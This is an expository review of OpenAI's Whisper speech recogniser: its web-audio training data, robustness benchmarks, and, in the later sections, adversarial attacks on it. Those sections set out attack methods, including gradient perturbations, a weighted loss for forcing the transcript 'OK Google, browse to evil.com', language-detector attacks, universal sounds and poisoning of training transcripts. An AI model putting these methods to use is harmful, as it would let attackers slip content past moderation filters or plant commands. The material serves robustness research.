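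Hardly anyone had asked whether reducing one weakness would also reduce the other. Likhomanenko and colleagues mention one speech experiment from 2018, in which training on adversarially perturbed audio consistently improved results on two tests of noisy speech. Nobody had properly tested the reverse, whether a recogniser that coped with a wide range of ordinary speech would also resist audio computed to make it fail.

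## Whisper and 680,000 hours of web audio, 2022

Even SpeechStew, Google's mixture of public datasets, had only about 5,100 hours of transcribed speech. Audio without transcripts was much easier to find, and some teams had trained models on a million hours of it. These models learn to represent sound well, but they need further training on a transcribed dataset before they can produce text. Radford and colleagues thought this last step made recognisers brittle, because a model trained on one dataset learns the quirks of that dataset along with the task. Radford had seen a clear case of this with an image model. Further training on ImageNet raised its accuracy on that dataset by 9.2% but did not improve its average accuracy on seven other collections of photographs of the same objects.

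OpenAI instead used weak supervision on a much larger scale. Two earlier groups had stopped requiring human-checked transcripts and had reached 10,000 and 30,000 hours of audio. Whisper's training set had 680,000 hours, including 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English and 125,000 hours of speech in other languages paired with English translations. The remaining 438,000 hours or so were in English, about 85 times as much speech as in SpeechStew.

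### Collecting and filtering the transcripts

The team gathered audio from the internet that already came with transcripts. The variety of voices, rooms and microphones was useful for training, but the uneven quality of the transcripts was a problem. When the team first inspected them, they found many poor ones.

Other speech recognisers had produced many of the web transcripts. Research on machine translation had found that training on a mix of human and machine-made text can seriously harm translation systems, so the Whisper team looked for signs that a machine had written a transcript. Older recognisers often left out features that are hard to infer from sound, such as exclamation marks, paragraph breaks and capital letters. The team removed transcripts that were entirely in capitals or had no commas, because a machine had probably written them.

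Another filter compared the language of the speech with the language of the text, using a separate classifier to identify each. If they disagreed, the team dropped the pair, unless the text was in English, in which case the pair became an example of translation into English. Mistakes by the audio classifier created false translation examples. Whisper's training set appeared to contain 9,000 hours of Welsh speech with English translations, more than it had for French or Spanish. Most of it was actually English speech that the classifier had mistaken for Welsh, paired with English captions.

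The team also removed near-duplicate transcripts. Misaligned text was harder to catch with a rule, so they trained an early version of the model and measured its error rate on each source in the training data. They then inspected sources by hand, starting with those that were large and had high error rates. They found recordings with only part of the speech transcribed, text that didn't line up with the audio, and machine-made captions that the first filter had missed.

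Finally, Whisper's developers cut the audio into 30-second segments and paired each with its transcript. They kept about a tenth of the segments without speech so that the model would learn to recognise when nobody was speaking. They barely changed the text, keeping its punctuation and capitals, so the model learned to produce both.

### Control tokens and the lack of augmentation

Whisper can transcribe speech, translate it into English, identify its language and mark when each phrase was spoken. The decoder uses a few control tokens before the text to specify these tasks. The first is a start marker, followed by a token for one of 99 languages or for no speech. The next token selects transcription or translation, and another can turn off timestamps. If timestamps are on, the decoder writes a time before and after each phrase, in steps of 20 milliseconds. An end marker closes the sequence.

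For half of the training examples, Radford and colleagues also gave the decoder the text that came just before the segment, hoping it would learn to use this context when the audio was ambiguous. The decoder is in effect a language model conditioned on audio, and they suspected that it accounted for part of Whisper's robustness. They did not test this, but suggested training a CTC version without a decoder to find out.

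The team used a standard encoder-decoder Transformer in five sizes, from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters, so that any improvement would be due to the data and not to a new architecture.

The Whisper team also left out data augmentation, the common practice of distorting training audio so that a model learns to handle distortion. The first models went through the data only two or three times, so there was little danger of memorising it, and the team relied on the variety already present. A later model, large-v2, trained for 2.5 times as long and did use augmentation. One technique, SpecAugment, blanks out random stretches of time and bands of frequency in the spectrogram. The others randomly skip layers of the network and vary how words are split into tokens.

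The changes in large-v2 made little difference for English. Average WER across 13 test sets was 12.9% for the original large model and 12.8% for large-v2. Facebook's joint model of 2020 had improved by five points on recordings made in homes when its designers added noise and echo to the training audio. Whisper apparently gained less because its web audio already contained enough poor recordings.

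### Equal on audiobooks, far apart elsewhere

The central result is a comparison with wav2vec 2.0, Facebook's model that learns first from untranscribed audio and then from transcripts. Radford and colleagues chose a version trained on LibriSpeech because its score on test-clean was the closest to Whisper's, with both models at a WER of 2.7%. Effective robustness measures how well a model does on other datasets given its score on a reference dataset. With equal reference scores, the two models should have done about equally well on other speech.

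| Test set | Kind of speech | wav2vec 2.0, WER (%) | Whisper large-v2, WER (%) | Fewer errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech test-clean | easier audiobooks | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Artie | volunteers reading, a subset of Common Voice | 24.5 | 6.2 | 74.7 |
| Common Voice | volunteers reading | 29.9 | 9.0 | 69.9 |
| Fleurs | sentences read aloud | 14.6 | 4.4 | 69.9 |
| TED-LIUM | TED talks | 10.5 | 4.0 | 61.9 |
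| CHiME-6 | conversations at home | 65.8 | 25.5 | 61.2 |
| VoxPopuli | European Parliament speeches | 17.9 | 7.3 | 59.2 |
| CORAAL | interviews with African American speakers | 35.6 | 16.2 | 54.5 |
| AMI, headset | meetings | 37.0 | 16.9 | 54.3 |
| Switchboard | telephone calls | 28.3 | 13.8 | 51.2 |
| CallHome | telephone calls | 34.8 | 17.6 | 49.4 |
| WSJ | news read aloud | 7.7 | 3.9 | 49.4 |
| AMI, distant microphone | meetings | 67.6 | 36.4 | 46.2 |
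| LibriSpeech test-other | harder audiobooks | 6.2 | 5.2 | 16.1 |
| Average without test-clean | | 29.3 | 12.8 | 55.2 |

The 55.2% is the mean of the 13 reductions above it. On Artie, for example, the reduction is (24.5 − 6.2) / 24.5, or 74.7%. Calculating the reduction from the two average error rates instead gives 56.3%, because datasets with high error rates then count for more.

The reduction is smallest on test-other, as expected, because those recordings also come from LibriSpeech, which wav2vec 2.0 was trained on. Excluding test-other raises the mean reduction to 58.5%.

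Whisper was still far from accurate on some of these tests, getting more than a third of the words wrong in meetings recorded by a distant microphone. Its 25.5% error rate on CHiME-6 isn't directly comparable with SpeechStew's best zero-shot result of 53.7%, because Radford and colleagues used recordings from microphones that the speakers wore, which are much easier to transcribe than recordings from across the room.

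Whisper large-v2 is a big model, and size might seem to explain its lead. The smallest Whisper makes that unlikely. With 39 million parameters it had a WER of 6.7% on test-clean, while the wav2vec 2.0 version that did best on the other test sets had 1.8%. Yet on the other 13 sets the two were level, at 22.9% and 23.0%. (The small Whisper had some help from a more thorough search for the best transcript.)

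### Choosing a different rival

The size of Whisper's lead depends a good deal on which model it is compared with. Radford and colleagues also tested another version of wav2vec 2.0, from a study of how changes in the kind of speech affect such models. It scored 2.6% on the audiobooks in test-clean, practically the same as Whisper, and averaged 23.7% on the other sets, compared with 29.3% for the first version. Whisper's advantage over this model is still very large, at 44% when calculated in the same way as the 55.2%.

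NVIDIA's CTC model had only 120 million parameters but averaged 12.0% on the same 13 test sets, slightly better than Whisper large-v2. NVIDIA had trained it on several thousand hours of existing datasets, much as Google did with SpeechStew. These included LibriSpeech, the *Wall Street Journal* recordings, Common Voice, VoxPopuli and Switchboard, so many of the tests used speech from the same sources as the training data.

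Six of the 13 sets are not closely related to anything on NVIDIA's list: TED talks, CORAAL, CHiME-6, Fleurs and both versions of the AMI meetings. Whisper leads on average across these six, with an error rate of 17.2% against 18.7%, though it loses on CORAAL and the headset version of AMI. CallHome is not on the list either, but it resembles the telephone calls that are. Including it narrows the lead to 17.3% against 17.7%.

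Whisper had a huge advantage over models trained on a single source, but only a small one on English over a model trained on a good mixture of public datasets. This fits what Facebook and Google had already found, that mixing sources accounts for most of the improvement in out-of-distribution performance. Web audio provided such a mixture in dozens of languages, without the need to assemble it from existing datasets.

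*Novel Speech Recognition Systems Applied to Forensics within Child Exploitation* (2023), an independent comparison in seven languages, also found that Whisper did better than wav2vec 2.0. Average WERs ranged across languages from 11.3% to 24.9% for Whisper and from 13.1% to 34.8% for wav2vec 2.0. Whisper's lead was clearest in bad acoustic conditions, but wav2vec 2.0 had lower error rates on some test sets, including the Spanish part of Common Voice.

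### Why "superhuman" recognisers did worse than people

In 2015 Baidu's team suspected that a general recogniser could improve little more on clean read speech. Later models improved on LibriSpeech by more than the team had expected, but they still did worse than people on other datasets.

Radford and colleagues argued that the comparison between people and models was unfair, usually in the models' favour. A person transcribing LibriSpeech has had little or no practice on it, so their score measures out-of-distribution generalisation. The score of a model trained on 960 hours of LibriSpeech and then tested on more of it shows how well the model has learned that dataset.

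If this is right, a model trained on broad data but not on LibriSpeech should have a pattern of scores like a person's, unremarkable on LibriSpeech and not much worse on other datasets. Whisper showed this pattern, and its best models, unlike those trained on LibriSpeech, scored within the statistical margin of error for the person Radford and colleagues used as a comparison.

The argument is convincing as a criticism of earlier claims about superhuman accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that Whisper generalises the way people do. The comparison included only one person, and a zero-shot test does not guarantee that the test speech differs from the training data. Hundreds of thousands of hours of English from the web must include plenty of talks, interviews and speeches like those in the test sets.

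### White noise and pub noise

Radford and colleagues added white noise (a steady hiss) or pub noise to the LibriSpeech test-clean recordings and compared Whisper with 14 other models. Twelve of these were trained on LibriSpeech, and the other two were NVIDIA models trained on mixtures that include it. All 14 had therefore been trained on similar speech, and only the added noise differed from their training data.

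At an SNR of 40 dB, with barely audible noise, many of the 14 other models beat Whisper. As the noise grew, Whisper's error rate rose more slowly than theirs. Once pub noise brought the SNR below 10 dB, where the noise has more than about a third of the amplitude of the speech, Whisper did better than all 14. NVIDIA's models had been the best in quiet conditions. The next best in quiet, which had learned to transcribe only from LibriSpeech, lost accuracy even faster than NVIDIA's.

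OpenAI did not add artificial noise to Whisper's training audio, so the model presumably learned to handle noise by training on noisy web recordings. This would also explain why its advantage over other models was clearest with pub noise, since people upload videos filmed in pubs. OpenAI did not test adversarial noise, which is computed to mislead the model.

### Whisper against professional transcribers

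To compare Whisper with skilled human transcribers, the team chose 25 recordings from a benchmark that Jason Kincaid had published in a blog article. The recordings included broadcasts, phone and internet calls, and meetings. Five commercial services transcribed them. Four used only human transcribers and beat Whisper by a fraction of a percentage point. The fifth, whose transcribers had software to help them, had a WER 1.15 percentage points lower than Whisper's.

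The test used only 25 recordings, and it makes Whisper look better than it is in one respect, because WER doesn't distinguish plausible slips from bizarre ones. For long recordings, the software moves through the audio in 30-second windows, using the model's own timestamps. The decoder sometimes made what Radford and colleagues called "decidedly non-human" errors, such as getting stuck repeating a phrase, skipping the first or last words of a segment, or writing text unrelated to the audio.

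Whisper's developers reduced these errors with a set of workarounds. If a file-compression program could shrink the output by a factor of more than 2.4, a sign of repetition, or if the model had assigned the output a low probability, the software tried again, choosing tokens more randomly. All the workarounds together lowered the average WER on seven sets of long recordings from 11.0% to 10.0%. The comparison with professionals also used the workarounds.

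Later studies with more listeners have mostly found that Whisper can match people in English. Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, played sentences to native British listeners in steady noise and pub noise, with some sentences spoken through a face mask. The newer Whisper large-v3 outperformed the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where they matched it. Pub noise was also where Whisper most clearly outperformed other recognisers.

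The models also made different errors from people. According to the University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, people who missed part of a sentence tended to write down a fragment. Whisper more often produced a complete, grammatical sentence with the wrong words in the gap, and wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish. *Automatic Recognition of Second Language Speech in Noise* (2024) also found that Whisper was at least as accurate as people, but that its answers differed from theirs, especially when the noise was loud.

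Room echo and languages other than English are harder for Whisper. In *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025) gave it audiologists' tests, which find the SNR at which a listener gets half the words right. On unpredictable sentences in American English, the largest model would have counted as mildly hearing-impaired. In German its threshold was 4.9 dB worse, and in rooms with echo it did at least 5.9 dB worse than people. They estimated that the same model could beat people with normal hearing on American English without echo, so the choice of sentences evidently matters a lot.

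*Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* (Aldholmi, 2026) found no significant overall difference between Whisper and 20 sighted listeners with normal hearing on Arabic speech. In the loudest noise, blind listeners reached 85% accuracy, compared with 55% for Whisper. The experiment used only 40 sentences, and listeners could replay each one as often as they liked.

### How much the amount of data mattered

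To see whether Whisper needed all 680,000 hours, Radford and colleagues trained the medium-sized model, with 769 million parameters, on random fractions of the data:

| Hours of training audio, all languages | English, average WER (%) | Other languages, average WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5 | 92.4 |
| 6,811 | 19.6 | 72.7 |
| 13,621 | 14.4 | 56.6 |
| 27,243 | 12.3 | 45.0 |
| 54,486 | 10.9 | 36.4 |
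| 681,070 | 9.9 | 29.2 |

(The English figures average 12 datasets, so they are not comparable with the 12.8% for large-v2.)

For English, nearly four-fifths of the total improvement came by 13,621 hours, or 2% of the data. The last step multiplied the data by 12.5 but lowered the WER by only one point. The team suggested that English recognition may already have been close to human accuracy, leaving little to gain, or that the model may have been too small or trained too briefly to make use of so much audio.

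According to OpenAI's *whisper large v3* documentation, this later model was trained on 1 million hours of weakly labelled audio and 4 million hours that large-v2 had transcribed, and it makes 10–20% fewer errors than large-v2 across a wide variety of languages. The original team, by contrast, had worked hard to keep machine-made transcripts out of the training data.

The other languages gained more from the later hours. Across languages, Radford and colleagues compared the amount of training audio with the WER on Fleurs, which has the same sentences in 102 languages. On logarithmic scales the points lay close to a straight line, with a squared correlation of 0.83, and the WER halved for every 16-fold increase in data. Since 2 is the fourth root of 16, the rule can be written as

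WER ∝ (hours of training audio)^(−1/4)

A language with 100 hours of training data and a WER of 40% would need 1,600 hours to reach 20% and 25,600 hours to reach 10%. A tenfold increase in data would cut errors by 44%, close to the 40% that Baidu measured in 2015. English no longer improved this quickly. At the same rate, the last step in the table would have reduced its WER from 10.9% to 5.8%, but it fell only to 9.9%.

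Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean did worse than the rule predicts. The team thought this might be because they are distant from the European languages that dominate the data, because the tokenizer suited their scripts badly, or because their transcripts were poorer. Most languages had less than 1,000 hours of data, and Whisper was useless for some of them. On Common Voice, large-v2 had a WER of 103% in Bengali and 128% in Mongolian. The claim that Whisper is robust applies mainly to English and other languages with a lot of data.

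Even in English, increasing the model's size barely reduced some errors. On European Parliament speeches by people with foreign accents, large-v2 had a WER of 18.6%, and the smallest Whisper, with one-fortieth of the parameters, had 18.8%. On the ordinary English speeches, the smallest model had a WER of 11.6% and large-v2 had 7.0%. Either a larger model doesn't solve the problem of accents, or the reference transcripts for the accented speeches contain many errors.

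The experiment with fractions of the data varied quantity but held diversity roughly constant, because even a random 2% of the web audio has nearly the full range of speakers, microphones and rooms. The results also don't give each model's LibriSpeech score next to its average, so they don't show whether more data raised effective robustness or just made the model better at everything, as happened when Taori and colleagues trained image models on fractions of ImageNet.

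### Text standardisation

Radford and colleagues checked whether their text standardisation favoured Whisper by repeating the scoring with rules that Koenecke's group had written independently for its study of racial disparities.

The choice of text normalisation rules made little difference on most datasets, but on Switchboard, CallHome and the news recordings, OpenAI's rules helped Whisper noticeably more than they helped other models. These rules treat "you're" and "you are" as the same, for instance, and "sixty-eight million dollars" as the same as "$68 million". Counting either form as correct may be reasonable, but it helps a model less if that model learned its spelling from the reference transcripts.

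This problem does not change the main result. Excluding the three affected datasets from the comparison with wav2vec 2.0 slightly raises the mean reduction in errors, from 55.2% to 56.8%. The comparison with NVIDIA's model is less certain, because the results are close enough that a small bias in scoring could change which model does better.

### Test material in the training data

Web audio could easily include the test recordings. OpenAI compared training transcripts with the test sets it considered most at risk and removed matches, but it names only the TED talks, so outsiders cannot tell whether it checked the others.

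This happens easily with text. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) traced LibriSpeech's development and test recordings to the books being read, and looked for those books in the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. The Pile contained the books behind 6,873 of the 11,126 recordings, or 62%. Because the finding concerns written text and language models, it is not direct evidence about Whisper, but audiobooks of the same novels are common on the web.

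If Whisper's training data included LibriSpeech's test recordings, its reference score would be too good and it would look less robust than it is, whereas overlap with the other test sets would make it look more robust. The results on the TED talks are reassuring, because the talks are the only test set for which the team says it removed matching transcripts, and Whisper made 61.9% fewer errors on them than wav2vec 2.0, more than its average advantage.

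### LibriSpeech as the reference

A more serious difficulty, found in research on images, is that a model's measured effective robustness can depend on the choice of reference test. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on captioned photographs from the web. The web models looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the reference test was drawn from the web photographs.

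The contradiction arises because a model does relatively badly on a reference test that does not match its training. A low reference score leads to a low prediction for new data, and the model then beats the prediction. Shi and colleagues corrected for this by predicting accuracy on new data from two reference scores, x and y, one for each source of training data:

logit(predicted accuracy) = a · logit(x) + b · logit(y) + c

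They fitted a, b and c to the whole group of models. Models trained on a web collection called LAION had an average effective robustness of 5.96 percentage points with ImageNet alone as the reference, and 0.00 with both references.

Whisper's comparison with wav2vec 2.0 has the same weakness. wav2vec 2.0 was trained on LibriSpeech and Whisper was not, at least not deliberately. A model that scores 2.7% on a dataset it was not trained on is probably a better recogniser in general than one that scores 2.7% after training on it. Some of the 55.2% may therefore reflect an uneven match. Nobody can say how much, because correcting for this requires a test set drawn from Whisper's own training data, and OpenAI released the model's weights and code but not its data.

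None of this changes the error rates. Someone transcribing a phone call cares that Whisper gets 14% of the words wrong and the LibriSpeech model 28%, whatever the reason. The undisclosed data matters more for explaining why Whisper does better, which researchers could only study properly by training on open web audio of their own.

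## The first adversarial tests of Whisper, 2022–2023

OpenAI had tested Whisper on new datasets and random noise, but not on sounds computed to cause transcription errors. Olivier and Raj, at Carnegie Mellon University, ran that test in October 2022, about a month after Whisper's release. They attacked the five multilingual models, from tiny to large, and the English-only versions of the four smaller sizes.

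To see what Whisper's training data contributed, they also attacked a model trained on LibriSpeech. The model was a 165-million-parameter Transformer encoder-decoder from SpeechBrain, an open-source speech toolkit. If Whisper's varied training audio protects it from adversarial perturbations as it does from noise, Whisper should withstand the attacks much better than the SpeechBrain model.

All the attacks were white-box, and the researchers fed the altered files directly into the models rather than playing them through a loudspeaker. For the untargeted attack, they took 75 recordings from LibriSpeech test-clean and ran 200 steps of PGD on each, keeping the perturbation at an SNR of 35 or 40 dB. Attacking Whisper medium took about two minutes per recording on a single data-centre graphics card. For comparison, they added white noise at an SNR of 0 dB, which made the noise as strong as the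 speech.

### Faint computed noise and loud random noise

These are the WERs in percent. The ending ".en" marks an English-only model.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean speech | White noise, 0 dB | PGD, 40 dB | PGD, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 165 | 2.4 | 89.1 | 63.2 | 75.9 |
| Whisper tiny.en | 39 | 3.4 | 89.6 | 87.8 | 99.0 |
| Whisper base.en | 74 | 3.0 | 64.7 | 81.7 | 92.8 |
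| Whisper small.en | 244 | 1.9 | 46.1 | 53.9 | 67.2 |
| Whisper medium.en | 769 | 1.7 | 40.3 | 39.3 | 52.9 |
| Whisper tiny | 39 | 5.8 | 93.2 | 96.1 | 103 |
| Whisper base | 74 | 3.4 | 77.9 | 80.4 | 90.3 |
| Whisper small | 244 | 2.0 | 52.0 | 61.5 | 75.4 |
| Whisper medium | 769 | 1.5 | 36.5 | 38.9 | 49.5 |
| Whisper large | 1,550 | 1.6 | 32.6 | 34.1 | 45.3 |

(The paper's description of the method gives 30 dB where its results have 35 dB. The 40 dB figures are the same in both places.)

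White noise as strong as the speech raised Whisper large's WER from 1.6% to 32.6%. A PGD perturbation at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, with 1/10,000 of that noise's energy, raised it to 34.1%. For six of the nine Whisper models, the WERs under the two disturbances were within three percentage points of each other.

Larger models were more robust, but all of them performed poorly under attack. Under the fainter attack, Whisper large got about a third of the words wrong, which is too many for useful captions and about 21 times its error rate on clean speech. Raising the perturbation by 5 dB, to about three times the energy, increased every Whisper model's WER by a further 7 to 14 percentage points.

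Little of Whisper's robustness to noise carried over to adversarial attacks. In white noise, the SpeechBrain model had a WER of 89.1%, against 46.1% for small.en and 52.0% for small, the Whisper models closest to it in size. Under PGD at 40 dB, the gap was much smaller, with WERs of 63.2% for the SpeechBrain model, 53.9% for small.en and 61.5% for small. Olivier and Raj concluded that Whisper's training had brought no improvement against untargeted attacks.

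That claim is slightly stronger than the table supports, since both small Whisper models did a little better than the SpeechBrain model at both SNRs. But they are also about one and a half times its size. The SpeechBrain model has 165 million parameters, which puts it between Whisper's base and small sizes, and its WER under PGD also falls between theirs, as one would expect if size mattered and training data didn't. In white noise, however, it did worse than even the base models.

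The comparison may have favoured the SpeechBrain model, which was trained on LibriSpeech and tested on LibriSpeech recordings. Familiar speech might have given it some protection, hiding a real benefit of Whisper's broader training. The study cannot show whether this happened, because it had only one such comparison model and did not run the untargeted attack on other kinds of speech. However, the recordings in the white-noise test were just as familiar, and the model failed badly on them.

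### The same test on larger samples

WER under attack varies widely between recordings, and 75 is a small sample. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) used 1,000 recordings from the same test set, and its 95% confidence interval for Whisper base at one setting was still 5 points either way. With a similar spread, 75 recordings would give an interval of about 19 points either way. The ten-point differences between the SpeechBrain and Whisper models under PGD may therefore be due to chance, but the jump from 1.6% to 34.1% is too large to be.

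Prescott and colleagues compared PGD with random noise under the same limit on each audio sample. They first scaled every recording so that its loudest sample was 1. These are the WERs in percent:

| Largest change to any sample | Whisper base, random noise | Whisper base, PGD | wav2vec 2.0 base, random noise | wav2vec 2.0 base, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 0.0001 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
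| 0.001 | 5.2 | 38.5 | 3.9 | 10.1 |
| 0.005 | 5.5 | 76.8 | 4.0 | 17.4 |
| 0.01 | 5.6 | 82.1 | 4.4 | 23.2 |
| 0.02 | 6.1 | 95.5 | 5.2 | 34.1 |

Random noise hardly affected Whisper at any of these levels. A computed perturbation with a limit of 0.001 did far more harm than random noise with a limit 20 times as high. At the lowest level, PGD added only 1.5 points, so the attack does little when the perturbation is small enough.

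Surprisingly, wav2vec 2.0 made far fewer errors than Whisper under attack here, though it makes many more on unfamiliar speech. This may be partly because wav2vec 2.0 is a CTC model and labels each frame separately, while Whisper's decoder can produce long stretches of unrelated text when it goes wrong. Whisper's confidence interval was also seven times as wide as wav2vec 2.0's, as would happen if some of its transcripts were badly wrong and others nearly intact, which fits this explanation.

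But this apparent resistance may be due more to the attack than to the model. In October 2026, Nafez and colleagues attacked a larger, multilingual wav2vec 2.0 and got WERs of 102% in Polish, 117% in Portuguese and 125% in Arabic. Their perturbations were also less noticeable as measured by PESQ, an automatic estimate of speech quality on which clean recordings score about 4.6. Their perturbed Polish recordings scored 3.0, while recordings with the loudest perturbations that Prescott's group computed for wav2vec 2.0 scored 1.6, yet those perturbations did less harm. The comparison is rough because the models and languages differ, but it suggests that the earlier search missed much more harmful perturbations.

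Nafez and colleagues ran these attacks to evaluate a defence, but their figures for undefended models also cover newer recognisers and other languages. They used about four hours of Common Voice recordings in each language and an SNR of at least 27 dB, which allows 20 times the energy of a 40 dB perturbation. The WER of Whisper large-v3-turbo, a faster version of large-v3, rose from 13.4% to 128.0% in Polish, from 16.9% to 158.6% in Portuguese and from 37.2% to 158.4% in Arabic. Whisper medium and MMS-1B, a CTC model from a project covering more than 1,000 languages, also had WERs above 100% in all three languages under attack. Large-v3-turbo was more accurate than medium on clean speech in every language, but less accurate under attack in Polish and Portuguese.

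The defence is meant for organisations that train a public model further on their own recordings. Without it, perturbations computed on the public model raised the adapted models' average WER from 16.4% to 92.6%. In an experiment with Polish parliamentary speech, Nafez and colleagues increased the extra training data from 30 hours to 1,000. The WER on clean recordings improved steadily, but the WER under attack fell by only four or five percentage points, to about 82%.

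The harm an attack does also depends on its search method. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang et al., 2026) attacked Whisper small on 999 LibriSpeech recordings using several methods, each run for 50 steps and tuned under the same minimum audio-quality standards. PGD raised the WER from 4.8% to 61.1%. Two variants that carry over momentum from earlier steps, so that one misleading gradient does not misdirect the search, raised it to 77.7% and 78.8%.

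The 2022 figures for Whisper are therefore probably too low as estimates of the worst case. Olivier and Raj's own results hint at this. When they ran a second version of PGD that limited each sample separately, Whisper large's WER reached 38.8% at an average SNR they put at 49 dB. Their main search, at 40 dB, reached only 34.1%, even though it allowed the perturbation about eight times as much energy.

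The reported SNR of 49 dB may be an overestimate. The perturbation could change each sample by at most 0.0015, on a scale where no sample can exceed 1. A steady perturbation at that limit would be 49 dB below the speech only if the speech had an average amplitude of about 0.4. Recorded speech is usually much quieter, so either the perturbation stayed well under its limit most of the time or the SNR was lower than reported.

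### Making Whisper write a chosen sentence

For the targeted attack, Olivier and Raj tried to make each model write "OK Google, browse to evil.com". They started from Carlini and Wagner's method, which tightens the limit on loudness each time the model produces the target. It had trouble with Whisper, and the first token of the sentence was particularly hard to obtain. The researchers therefore doubled that token's weight. If ℓ₁ is the loss on the first token, ℓ₂ the loss on the second, and so on up to token n, the attack minimises

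(2ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃ + … + ℓₙ) / (n + 1)

plus a penalty on the perturbation's energy. In a target of eight tokens, the first then carries 2/9 of the weight instead of 1/8.

The start may have been difficult because the decoder predicts each token partly from the ones before it. Once "OK" is in the transcript, "Google" becomes more likely. The first token has no earlier words to support it, so the attacker has to overcome the evidence of the sound without that help.

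Each search ran for up to 2,000 steps, or about 25 minutes per recording for Whisper medium, so the researchers used only 17 recordings. They counted a success only when the model wrote the exact sentence.

| Model size | English-only: successes out of 17 | English-only: mean SNR (dB) | Multilingual: successes out of 17 | Multilingual: mean SNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 16 | 41.3 | 14 | 36.6 |
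| base | 17 | 38.7 | 13 | 35.1 |
| small | 14 | 40.0 | 9 | 32.0 |
| medium | 13 | 40.5 | 11 | 29.5 |
| large | no such model | | 14 | 26.6 |

The attack on the SpeechBrain model succeeded for all 17 recordings, at a mean of 37 dB. Success rates against the Whisper models ranged from 53% to 100%, and the multilingual models were harder to attack. Across the four sizes with both versions, 60 of 68 attempts succeeded on English-only models and 47 of 68 on multilingual ones. Successful perturbations also had to be louder for the multilingual models, by about 4 or 5 dB for tiny and base, 8 dB for small and 11 dB for medium.

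Olivier and Raj thought that multilingual training might give some protection against targeted attacks, but it gave none against untargeted ones. At 40 dB, the multilingual base and medium models did about as well as their English-only counterparts, and the multilingual tiny and small models did about eight points worse.

The paper counts an attack as successful only if the SNR is above 30 dB, yet the successful attacks on the two largest multilingual models, medium and large, have mean SNRs of 29.5 and 26.6 dB. The simplest explanation for this contradiction is that the researchers did not apply the threshold to these results, in which case some of the 11 and 14 successes should not count. Whisper large's high score would then not show that it is easier to fool than small, because the perturbations that fooled it had about three and a half times the energy of those that fooled small.

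Later work suggests that many of the attacks failed because the search was too short. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) attacked 100 LibriSpeech recordings, giving each its own target sentence and 4,000 steps. They used three copies of Whisper that they had further trained on LibriSpeech, each at a different numerical precision (the format in which the computer stores and rounds numbers). The attack produced the exact target in all 100 cases for two copies and in 92 for the third. Success rates were similarly close to 100% on a CTC model and two other encoder-decoders. Pizarro and colleagues averaged the SNR over short frames, so their decibel figures are not comparable with those in the table.

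In the same experiment, Pizarro and colleagues computed perturbations on a copy of Whisper at 32-bit precision, then ran that copy at 16-bit precision. The perturbations failed to produce the exact target sentence in 61% or 72% of cases, depending on the 16-bit format. On clean speech, the change of format made almost no difference to Whisper. An attacker who knows about this can optimise for all the formats at once, which restored complete success on the CTC models where the researchers tried it.

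Attackers can also make a model output a sentence of their choice without tailoring a sound to the recording. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) placed a short sound before the speech and succeeded in 93.4% of attempts on average across 13 open models.

### Misleading the language detector

Whisper's multilingual models have a weakness that English-only models lack. If the user doesn't supply the language token, the model predicts it from the audio, and all the text that follows depends on that prediction. An attacker can therefore target only the language prediction, which is a simple classification over a fixed list of languages.

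Olivier and Raj used projected gradient descent to make Whisper medium detect the language of recordings as English, Tagalog or Serbian. They tested the attack on 100 Common Voice sentences in each of seven languages. It took only 30 steps at a signal-to-noise ratio of 45 dB, where the added sound has about 1/32,000 of the speech's energy.

The attack did more harm when Whisper had less training data in the language actually spoken. Armenian and Lithuanian had little, and their WERs rose above 100%. For Czech, Danish and Indonesian, which had more, the attack could push the WER to 75% or higher. Italian and English were among the best represented, and their WERs rose by 16 to 60 points. In the languages with little data, the transcripts were mostly a nonsensical mixture of the true language and the false one.

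The WERs above 100% somewhat overstate the effect of the attack. Whisper makes many errors in languages with little training data even without an attack, as its developers had found, so Armenian and Lithuanian started with higher error rates than Italian. It still makes sense that the attack did less damage in Italian, because a decoder trained on thousands of hours of a language can partly recover the words despite the wrong language label, and Whisper was trained on far less Armenian.

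Serbian was the most harmful false language for most of the true languages, but not for Danish or Indonesian. The researchers left open whether similarity between the true and false languages matters.

They then computed a universal perturbation, a single 30-second sound meant to make Whisper identify the language of any recording as Serbian. They optimised it on 70 sentences, ten from each language, and tested it on the separate sets of 100. At an SNR of almost 40 dB, it raised the WER by 20 to 40 points in every language, less than the tailored perturbations did.

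Users who know which language to expect can take the easy precaution of setting the language token themselves. Whisper then skips language detection, so the attacker has to attack the transcription itself. This doesn't help a service that accepts uploads in any language.

### Uploads, loudspeakers and newer recognisers

Olivier and Raj acknowledged that their attacks, except for the universal sound, could not be used on a person speaking live, because each perturbation took time to compute for one particular recording. The attacks are better suited to uploads, which an attacker can prepare in advance. An attacker could get hateful audio past a filter, or use a targeted attack to make a harmless recording look hateful and have a platform remove it.

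They also mentioned data poisoning, in which an attacker alters recordings that someone will later transcribe with Whisper to make training data. This has since become more plausible because OpenAI trained Whisper large-v3 partly on audio that large-v2 had transcribed. They found that adding random noise to the input as a defence undid part of the damage but made clean speech harder to transcribe.

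None of their sounds had to work after being played through a loudspeaker in a room and recorded by a microphone. Liao and colleagues tried this in 2026 with an attack that works differently from PGD. Their software converts the recording into the internal features of another speech model, WavLM, and alters those features to raise Whisper small's error. A second network then synthesises new audio from the altered features. This changes the whole recording slightly instead of adding a separate layer of noise.

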